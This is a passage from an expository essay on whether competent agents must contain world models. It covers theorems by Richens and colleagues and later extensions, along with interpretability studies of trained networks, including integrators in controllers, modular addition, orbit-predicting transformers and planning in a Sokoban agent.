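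The *agent-like structure problem* is a demanding version of the question. Suppose a system reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states, whatever obstacles it meets. Must it contain a world model and a search process that takes in a goal and returns a plan? A solution has to show that these are distinct parts of the system, not just that the system behaves as if it had them.

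An agent may be competent without keeping a model of the world. A program could start with a rough plan, sample a few possible models of the world, adjust the plan to do better in them, discard the models and repeat. Given enough computing time, it might act just like a program that first built one careful model and then planned with it, but its memory would not contain that model.

The AI safety researcher who compared the clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton hoped to turn the internal model principle into a solution, but found several obstacles. The abstract version's error-feedback premise excludes competent agents that keep correcting themselves in response to what they observe. The abstract version also assumes a deterministic world, since a controller that runs by itself can't stay in step with random events. The model it guarantees covers only the states where nothing needs correcting.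 A ship's pilot with such a model would know how the ship handles in harbour but not how to bring it in from a storm. Finally, the two clocks show that the controller doesn't have to do anything.

### A choice between two goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem with none of these limitations, although it does not show that the agent has separate parts for modelling and planning. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s' with a fixed probability, P(s' | s, a). The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities to within a stated error.

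The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either make a series of repairs to a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

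The agent is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every goal and every history of events. Richens and colleagues assume only that the policy is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 - δ) times the best chance any policy could have, where δ is the *failure rate*. They make no assumptions about how the agent works, how it learned or whether it is rational.

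The proof recovers each probability by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a researcher wants to know the probability p that a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. The researcher gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Press the blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

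The robot has to commit itself with its first press. It can't influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button that goes with the likelier outcome. If p is 0.3, the chances are these:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Blue |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

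An optimal robot switches from blue to red at k = 3, so the researcher divides 3 by 10 and estimates p as 0.3. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, because the robot would switch at 3 for any p between about 0.26 and 0.36. The researcher needs to see only the robot's first press for each value of k and never has to watch it push the door. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

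A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could press red at k = 2, because its chance of success would be 0.38, just over 60 per cent of the best available. At k = 1 it would still have to press blue. If the researcher knows only that the failure rate is at most 0.4, a switch at k = 3 implies that p is between about 0.22 and 0.40.

### Depth, failure and rare events

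Richens and colleagues prove that, for goals of depth n, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 - p) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ))]

Each push counts as two sub-goals, one to reach the door and push it and one for the result. With the first button press, ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. For p = 0.3 the bound takes these values:

| Pushes | Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
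| 10 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Even a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have an accurate model if it maintains that success rate on long enough goals. Its goals must involve ten times as many pushes to guarantee the same model accuracy as for an optimal robot. When failures are rare and goals are long, the error shrinks faster than the table shows, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

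The theorem allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If pushing the door has a one in a thousand chance of setting off an alarm, the error bound for a hundred pushes is about 0.003, so a model that puts the chance at zero is within the bound. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to know whether an AI system understands a rare disaster.

In an earlier paper, from 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals, so the agent needs less causal knowledge. If two features of the environment are related at the same moment, you generally can't tell from the transition probabilities which one causes the other, and an agent can achieve every goal without knowing.

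### Immediate goals and single goals

The theorem guarantees nothing about agents whose goals all concern the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. Suppose the robot can push the door, which opens it with probability 0.3, or pull it, which opens it with probability 0.2. It should push, but it would also be right to push if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8. In general, any policy that is optimal for immediate goals is also optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and the probability of a given outcome in such an environment can be anything from 0 to 1.

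The robot's choice still shows that pushing is at least as good as pulling. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much information of this kind a policy carries. The agent maximises a single reward that depends on the state of the environment, and it chooses its action from the present state alone. If an observer initially regards all environments with n states and m actions as equally likely, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

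With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ possible policies, about a million. Each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Ties are too rare to matter. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in 4¹⁰, which amounts to 20 bits of information. But a full description of the environment takes 360 independent numbers, nine for each of the 40 combinations of state and action, so the policy provides on average only about an eighteenth of a bit per number.

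The result holds for any reward that is not the same in every state, and even for an agent that looks only one step ahead, provided it might start in any state. The amount of information could not be larger, because a table that lists one of four actions for each of ten states holds only 20 bits. The door-pushing robot can reveal much more because its policy has separate entries for every goal. A researcher can therefore infer little about an agent's knowledge of the environment's other workings from superb performance on one task, but a great deal from moderate success on a wide range of long tasks.

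### Experiments and extensions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of eleven levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the maximum depth to 600 lowered these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031.

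Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. In 500 steps, an agent sees each of the 100 combinations of state and action only about five times, so its choices reflect a poor model. Deeper goals only reveal that model more exactly.

At every level of experience, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked, and its average error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth that agents could handle with an average failure rate of 4 per cent. Nayebi has since proved a theorem for this situation, which uses the average failure rate over a set of test goals to bound the average error in the recovered model. It also covers agents that choose partly at random.

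The experiment is weaker evidence that models emerge unprompted, because the researchers built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The recovery procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment tests the procedure well, but it can't show that an agent designed without a model would acquire one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) comes closer to showing this, because its agents learn only *Q-values*, which are estimates of the future reward each action will bring. In a simulated task in which a jointed arm reaches for a target, the paper extracts an accurate model of the arm's movement from Q-values for only four goals. The models extracted from better-performing agents were more accurate. However, Q-values contain more information than choices, because they also rate the actions the agent rejects.

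*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half. A robot that chose its button by coin toss would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also proves that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the robot might have to bet either that the door will open on the first push or that it will stay shut for k pushes in a row. If the chance p that a push opens the door is 0.3, the robot should bet on the door staying shut when k is 3 (a chance of 0.34) but not when k is 4 (0.24). Those two choices show that p is between 0.28 and 0.32.

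A single failure rate for all goals may be an unrealistic assumption, because small shortfalls compound. If an agent is 99 per cent as likely as the best possible agent to complete each sub-goal, it is only 37 per cent as likely to complete a hundred in a row. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that every suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state exceeds any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal.

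They therefore look for guarantees about one transition at a time. An agent that uses websites might have an accurate model of logging in, which many tasks require, but a poor model of pages it never needs. Their basic procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model of a known environment but can't be used to learn about an unknown one.

### What "contains" means

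The theorem resembles the internal model principle in form, with the range of goals in place of the class of disturbances:

| | Internal model principle | Richens and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Required ability | Remove the error left by every disturbance in a class | Come close to the best possible success rate on every goal up to some depth |
| Effect of widening the range | The system needs further components, such as an oscillator for sine waves | The agent needs more accurate probabilities |
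| Content of the model | How disturbances behave, and their present value | How the environment responds to each action |
| Case with no guarantee | An output that never reacts | An agent with only immediate goals |
| Where the model is | In variables computed from the system's internal state | In the policy as a whole |

An integrator has a definite form but almost no content. The model recovered from an AI agent has the content that the psychologists and roboticists wanted, because anyone who has it can compare actions before taking them, but the theorem doesn't determine what form the model takes inside the agent.

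Richens and colleagues hold that an agent contains a world model if a procedure can compute one from its policy. They argue that the information must come from the policy, because the policy is the procedure's only input and the same procedure works for every competent agent and every environment of the assumed kind. The procedure is fixed before anyone knows how the environment behaves, unlike the grouping of states that made Thobani's rock a model of the waves. Researchers who look inside neural networks also use procedures to recover models, but they often train these procedures on labelled examples, which can make it unclear whether the model was in the network or in the trained procedure. Any model that can be recovered from a network's choices must also be recoverable from its internal activity, because that activity produces the choices.

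The argument shows that the information is present, but not that any part of the agent works as a model. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would have the same policy as a planner, so by this definition it would contain the same world model. For this reason, the agent-like structure problem excludes results about behaviour alone. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of the information they measure.

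Harwood and colleagues also find the goals in the theorem unnatural, and remark that achieving them is equivalent to modelling the individual probabilities. The researcher in effect asks the robot whether the door will open more than k times in ten, and the robot counts as competent if it answers correctly. Cifuentes points out that the rest of the task requires no skill, because the goal has no time limit. After pressing the right button, the robot could wander at random until it happened to push the door ten times.

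This makes the theorem less surprising, but it doesn't undermine the proof. It matters more when researchers apply the theorem to AI systems tested only on ordinary tasks, which may not include goals of this kind. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, but leave finding them to future work. More generally, Nayebi states that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

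A researcher must also know what the agent is trying to achieve. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour, even in principle. The theorem avoids this problem because the researcher sets the goal and assumes that the agent pursues it. An AI system with unknown goals would not meet that assumption. The same work lists recovering world models from behaviour as an open problem and notes that the procedure behind the 2024 causal result needs unlimited exact queries to the policy.

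Even when the goal is known, a researcher can't easily check that the agent is competent, because the failure rate compares the agent's success with the best possible success, which depends on the probability the researcher is trying to find. Because p is 0.3, the robot can succeed at most 65 per cent of the time at k = 3. A researcher who saw it succeed that often but did not know p could conclude only that its failure rate was at most 0.35. By contrast, a biologist does not need to know the size of the disturbance to see that a cell's output has returned to its earlier level.

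### When the agent has to remember

The agents that Richens and colleagues study don't need memory like the integrator's, because they always see the full state of the environment. Nayebi proves that agents that see only part of the state need memory to succeed.

Suppose two equally likely histories lead to the same present view of a door, but the door will open with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The agent has to bet on whether it will open. If its memory is in the same state after both histories, it must bet the same way after both, or choose its bet with the same probabilities. Its average failure rate is then 0.44, whichever way it bets. An agent with a lower failure rate must be in different memory states after the two histories. This is close to Wonham's reasoning, but Nayebi derives the difference in memory from success at the task instead of assuming detectability.

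In the earlier theorems, a researcher recovers the model by giving the agent different tasks and comparing its responses. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends this approach to an agent that is not explicitly told its task and observes only its own history, so whatever it knows about its environment must be in its memory. The paper then examines what further conditions would allow someone to decode the environment's dynamics from that memory. An experimenter with access to a trained network can test such predictions directly by checking whether the network's internal state differs after histories that call for different actions.

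## What has been found inside trained networks

The closest test of the necessity theorems would be to train a network to return its output to a set level after a step, and then to look inside it for an integrator. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Finding gene network topologies for given biological function with recurrent neural network*, did most of this. A *recurrent* network passes its state from one time step to the next, so it can hold a memory. Theirs stood for two genes, whose products have levels g₁ and g₂, and an input I:

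dg₁/dt = f₁(g₁, g₂, I) - g₁

dg₂/dt = f₂(g₁, g₂, I) - g₂

A small neural network computed the production rates f₁ and f₂. Training adjusted it until the output g₁ followed a target curve, which rose quickly after a step in I and then returned more slowly to its old level. The target did not constrain g₂.

The trained network adapted with a negligible lasting error. To find out how, the researchers varied g₁, g₂ and I and recorded the effect on each production rate. The network contained both a negative feedback loop and an incoherent feedforward circuit, although either alone would have been enough for adaptation. They then deleted links one at a time, the counterpart of knocking out genes, always choosing the link whose loss mattered least and retraining the network after each deletion. This left only a feedforward circuit. When they first cut the link from I to g₂, which rules out feedforward,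 the same procedure left only a feedback loop. Ma and colleagues had found the same two arrangements in their search through three-enzyme circuits.

A few networks adapted in a third way, which counts against this agreement. In these networks, the input I slowly raised g₂, which switched g₁ on at low levels and off again at high levels. This happened when Shen and colleagues trained with input steps of only one height. Varying the height eliminated such solutions, so the narrower task had produced a different mechanism.

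The study mapped links and did not test whether any variable integrates the error, but the equations partly answer this. At rest, g₂ equals f₂. If f₂ depends only on g₁, then g₂ can't rest at different levels while g₁ stays the same, so the feedback loop can adapt only approximately. For exact integration, g₂ would need to stimulate its own production just enough to offset its loss.

In *GenAI-Net*, Filo, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained an AI system to design chemical networks that adapt. The system adds reactions from a library one at a time, and a simulator scores the finished network. In one task, the network had to hold a molecule at each of three set points while the molecule broke down at three different rates. With two controller molecules and up to five added reactions, the system found 100 different networks that could do this, many of which used the binding reaction of antithetic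 control. With a single controller molecule it found nine, including one in which the same reaction both sensed the output and corrected it. Exact adaptation requires integral feedback in this task because the disturbance acts directly on the output, but a hundred different designs met that requirement.

### Controllers that face a constant push

Engineers also train neural networks to control machines, where a constant push is a common disturbance. Many of these controllers compute each action from the present measurements alone. *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (2024) notes that such a controller cannot remove a lasting offset by itself, and suggests giving it an extra state as memory. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) adds an integrating state to controllers trained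 by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. This agrees with the theory, but the engineers supplied the integrator, so it doesn't show that training would have produced one.

The standard industrial controller, called PID, adds three terms proportional to the error, its running sum and its latest rate of change. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, write it as a recurrent network that stores two numbers, the running sum and the previous error. They compared the two forms in 504 simulated runs on eight kinds of machine, and the actions and outputs agreed to within 4 parts in a trillion.

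The two forms have different internal signals. Suppose the proportional gain is 1, the rate-of-change gain is 0.1 and the time step is 0.02. Leaving out the running sum, the network multiplies the present error by 6 and the previous error by -5. A steady error of 0.1 then gives 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1, as the proportional term would, but neither signal in the network is the proportional term. This change of coordinates doesn't change the controller's behaviour, but it does affect learning. Training the network's own weights took at least 35,668 steps, while training the three gains took at most 156. If the number of training steps is limited, the choice of coordinates could therefore affect how close a network gets to the best controller.

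Félix-Arredondo and colleagues also prove a limit on the LSTM, a widely used recurrent network. Its output is bounded, so it can't reproduce a running sum that grows forever, such as the sum of a constant error. It can learn to approximate the sum over the durations it was trained on. In a working feedback loop the limit may not matter, because the error dies away and the sum levels off. Like *E. coli* with its limited methylation sites, a bounded network would run out of range only when the disturbance was too large.

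Their longest experiment came close to the missing test. Halfway through each run, a constant push began to act on the machine, and a controller could cancel it only through integral action. The October 2026 plan included ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs with no PID part, but the team dropped them to save computing time. Every network they tested had an integrator built in from the start.

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, watched a network acquire a memory that its task required. They trained 100 artificial neurons to bring a sliding mass to rest at a target. The network received the mass's position but not its velocity. Early in training, it pushed the mass back toward the target with a force k times the distance between them. Each time step then multiplies the size of the swing by √(1 + k), so with k = 0.1 the swing grows about elevenfold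 over the 50 steps of an episode. No positive k stops the growth, and a negative k drives the mass away. A linear controller that stabilises the mass must therefore have a memory from which the velocity can be calculated.

Training progress stalled until the network had learned to infer velocity and the loop became stable. This fits the argument, which would have been wrong if the loop had become stable while the network still responded only to position. The task included no constant disturbance, so it did not require an integrator.

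The memory a controller needs may hold something other than a copy of the environment's state. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control of Second Order Systems* (2022) examined a network that tunes a PID controller for many different industrial processes. Its internal state encoded how strongly and how quickly the process responds, which are properties of the plant rather than the disturbance. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a recurrent controller's state tracks how the expected future cost would change if the situation changed slightly. They trained some of their networks to match this quantity, so those results show that it is useful to store, but not that networks always learn it without being trained to.

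### Where a network keeps a running total

An integrator in a trained network may be hard to locate. Fanthomme and Monasson, in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks trained to keep several running totals at once. The combined activity of the neurons varied along only about as many dimensions as there were totals, but each neuron carried some information about every total. Antithetic control similarly spreads its integrator over two proteins, but in these networks each total may be spread over all the neurons.

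Pruning can make such a mechanism visible. Munro, Shupe and Fetz (1994), in *Integration and Differentiation in Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to compute a leaky integral, deleted the units that did little, merged redundant ones and retrained. The small network that remained showed how the computation worked. *Untangling the hairball* (2017) applies the same idea to models of cells. It simplifies an adapting feedback network of six equations and 12 parameters while preserving its function, and recovers integral feedback with two nodes.

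The total may also be stored in the network's connections rather than in its activity. In *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning*, a recurrent network uses an error signal to correct sudden disturbances to its output. When the same disturbance returns trial after trial, a learning rule driven by that signal gradually changes the connections between neurons until they compensate for it. The changes in the network's activity matched recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys. A researcher who looked for the stored correction only in the neurons' activity would miss the connections that hold it.

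The opposite mistake is to see an internal model where there is none. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that the internal states of fully trained recurrent agents consistently settle into repeating cycles as the agents act. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotating patterns in a network that corrects disturbances to an arm's posture, and in the sensory signals that reach it. A cycle can therefore arise from the loop between a network and its surroundings, so the agents' cycles are not necessarily the oscillators that the internal model principle requires for sine waves. One could test whether the network can produce the cycle alone by cutting off its input, as biologists do when they keep a circadian clock in constant darkness.

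### Two algorithms for addition, or one

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Networks that learn it often represent the numbers as points on a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms they use to add numbers represented this way.

The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, where 2 is. To do this, the network has to multiply its inputs together.

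The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. For 9 and 5, the midpoint is in the direction of 7, and for 1 and 1, it is at 1, directly opposite 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so the network only has to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and standard network components compute absolute values easily.

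Networks that use the two algorithms can give identical final answers, but their scores for all the possible answers can distinguish them. The midpoint of two numbers on opposite sides of the circle lies near the centre, where all the slices meet, so the Pizza algorithm should give less clear-cut scores for such pairs. The equivalent in cells is to record the whole pulse after a step change in input, not just the resting level.

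*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two algorithms are the same at a more abstract level. Its argument builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The networks add modulo 59, which is prime, so they can't use the theorem exactly. But one group of neurons responds most strongly to numbers about 3.93 apart, which is nearly a test of the remainder after division by 4. Other groups have other spacings, and the combined scores of all the groups pick out the answer.

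The paper found these groups in a Pizza network from the earlier study, just as in a Clock network. Without them, the claim of a single algorithm would have failed. After the inputs were suitably renumbered, the Pizza neurons looked identical to simpler ones. The Clock and Pizza networks are related much like the feedforward and feedback versions of the toy circuit. As with those circuits, the difference still matters to someone who wants to intervene, because disabling multiplication would break the Clock network but not the Pizza network.

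### Good orbits without Newton

The networks that learned addition had a recognisable algorithm, but Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report a network that performed well without the structure one might expect. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planets orbiting a sun. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen before. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's mechanics or, like Kepler, only the shapes of orbits.

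Researchers often look for such knowledge with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues give two reasons why this may mislead. Several descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activity, and a probe doesn't show which one the network uses. The result also depends on which description the researcher probes for. In networks trained on the board game Othello, earlier researchers got different results when they probed for the usual board and for a version that inverts the board according to whose turn it is.

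Their alternative, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how a network generalises from a little new data. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1, train the network briefly on a few labelled games and look at its answers for other games. They repeat this with many sets of labels and compute two scores:

- how often two games that reach the same board receive the same answer;
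- how often two games that reach different boards receive different answers.

A network that always output 0 would get a perfect score on the first measure and no points on the second. The scores depend only on which games share a board, so changing coordinates inside the network does not affect them. A biologist who exposes an adapted cell to a ramp uses a similar strategy, because new conditions can distinguish mechanisms that behave alike under the old ones.

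For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an ideal learner given the true Newtonian quantities. A close match would have refuted their conclusion, but the match was poor. They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force at each point of an orbit. Its predictions were bad, and the formulas they fitted to those predictions were nonsensical laws of gravity that changed with the slice of data. The Othello networks tended to group games by the legal next moves instead of by the position on the board. Networks with better scores also learned related new tasks better, so the measure has some practical value.

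None of this contradicts a necessity theorem, because the training task did not require Newton's laws, as Nayebi's result on untested distinctions would suggest. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so each planet traces a fixed ellipse, and a network can extrapolate an ellipse without any concept of force. The bad force predictions are still surprising, because the force along a single orbit always points towards the sun and depends only on distance, so positions determine it up to a constant factor. However, the method measures what a network uses when it learns something new, and the network might contain information that a short round of training does not bring into use.

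### Plans inside a puzzle-solving agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) identifies the structure the researchers were looking for and shows that the network uses it. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. The agent is *model-free*, which means its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no planning procedure. It learned from 250 million moves. Agents of this design were already known to play better when given extra computing time before a move, which suggests planning but is only behavioural evidence.

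Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probe had 160 adjustable weights and took as input the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for a single square.

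To check that the probes were not working out the moves themselves, the team trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of on the network's activity. These probes did far worse, so the information about future moves came from the network.

The decoded moves usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive steps of computation, the agent extended several routes at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked.

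A probe can accurately read information that the rest of the network doesn't use. A fluorescent protein that only reports a cell's output would pass a probing test too. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity to represent a different route, and found that they could steer the agent into forming and following the new plan. Muzzey and colleagues had similarly intervened in yeast, using a drug to switch off Hog1. The intervention on the network was more specific because it changed the content of a memory rather than disabling a component, and the agent's behaviour matched the new content. If the altered plan had had no effect, or had only made the agent play badly, that would have been evidence against the claim that the network uses the plan.

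The evidence comes from one agent playing one game, and the design of the network probably helped. Its internal layout matches the board's grid, and it processes each position three times before it moves, which suits a plan that improves square by square. The researchers also count an agent as planning if it predicts the consequences of its actions by any method. They did not find a separate model of the rules that a distinct search process uses, so the result falls short of what the agent-like structure problem requires. It does go beyond the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which leaves open what happens inside the agent.

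### Language models

Bush and colleagues see a parallel in DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which sometimes stops and corrects itself in its written reasoning. That comparison is based only on behaviour. To match the Sokoban result, researchers would have to find a plan in the model's internal activity, change it, and show that what the model writes changes accordingly.

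Integral control has also reached language models, though as an addition from outside. Engineers can *steer* a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity as it generates each *token* (a word or piece of a word). *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), from November 2026, analyses a controller that adjusts the strength of this push by using the present error and a leaky average of past errors. At rest the leaky average equals the error itself, so it can't supply a lasting correction once the error is zero. The remaining offset is

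N / [1 - φ + g(κₚ + κᵢ)]

where N is the constant push that causes the offset, φ is the share of an error that carries over to the next token, g is the strength of the steering, and κₚ and κᵢ are the gains on the present error and on the average. If φ is 0.9, g is 1 and κₚ is 0, raising κᵢ from 0 to 0.1 halves the offset from 10N to 5N. Raising it further shrinks the offset but never removes it, as with the leaky integrators in growing cells. The analysis describes the added controller, and says nothing about whether the language model contains an integrator of its own.

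A search for one would be especially difficult because a transformer has access to the text it has already processed or generated. It could recompute a running total at each token instead of carrying it forward in a single variable. The argument that a memory must exist would still hold, but the text could be that memory.

### How trained networks differ from cells

Training usually calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error and adjusts all the weights together, whereas in evolution, mutations arise at random and some survive. To measure how selective training can be, Shen and colleagues trained 200 small networks to oscillate in response to one input and stay switched on in response to another, and obtained 64 different wirings. A separate search through 2,304 wirings, using standard biochemical equations, found 104 that could do the task. Only 21 wirings appeared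 in both sets, and most of the wirings found by training belonged to one family. Changing the training procedure shifted the networks towards another family. How often a mechanism appears in trained networks is therefore a poor guide to how often it appears in cells.

Trained networks also tend to have far more adjustable parameters than their task requires, and ordinary training does little to remove the excess. A standard penalty on large weights hardly reduced the number of links in Shen and colleagues' networks. Cells, by contrast, use energy and material to make every protein, so natural selection at least somewhat favors losing useless ones. But a large network can still work in a simple way. Ger and Barak found that training changed the connections among their 100 neurons in a very regular pattern, and a model with only four variables reproduced the main stages of learning. Bordelon,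 Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) stress that it is hard to train recurrent networks to remember over long periods, so spare neurons do not guarantee a good integrator.

The greatest practical difference is that researchers have more access to a trained network than to a cell. They can record every neuron, set any of them to any value, repeat a run exactly and train the network again from a new starting point. Neumann and colleagues had to follow signalling in *E. coli* using two fluorescent proteins, and nobody can rerun the evolution of chemotaxis. Biologists do have the advantage that they can study a cell's parts separately, as they did with the enzymes of chemotaxis. An artificial neuron has no chemistry to study, only connections to other neurons, so researchers have to establish its role almost entirely by experimenting on the network that contains it.
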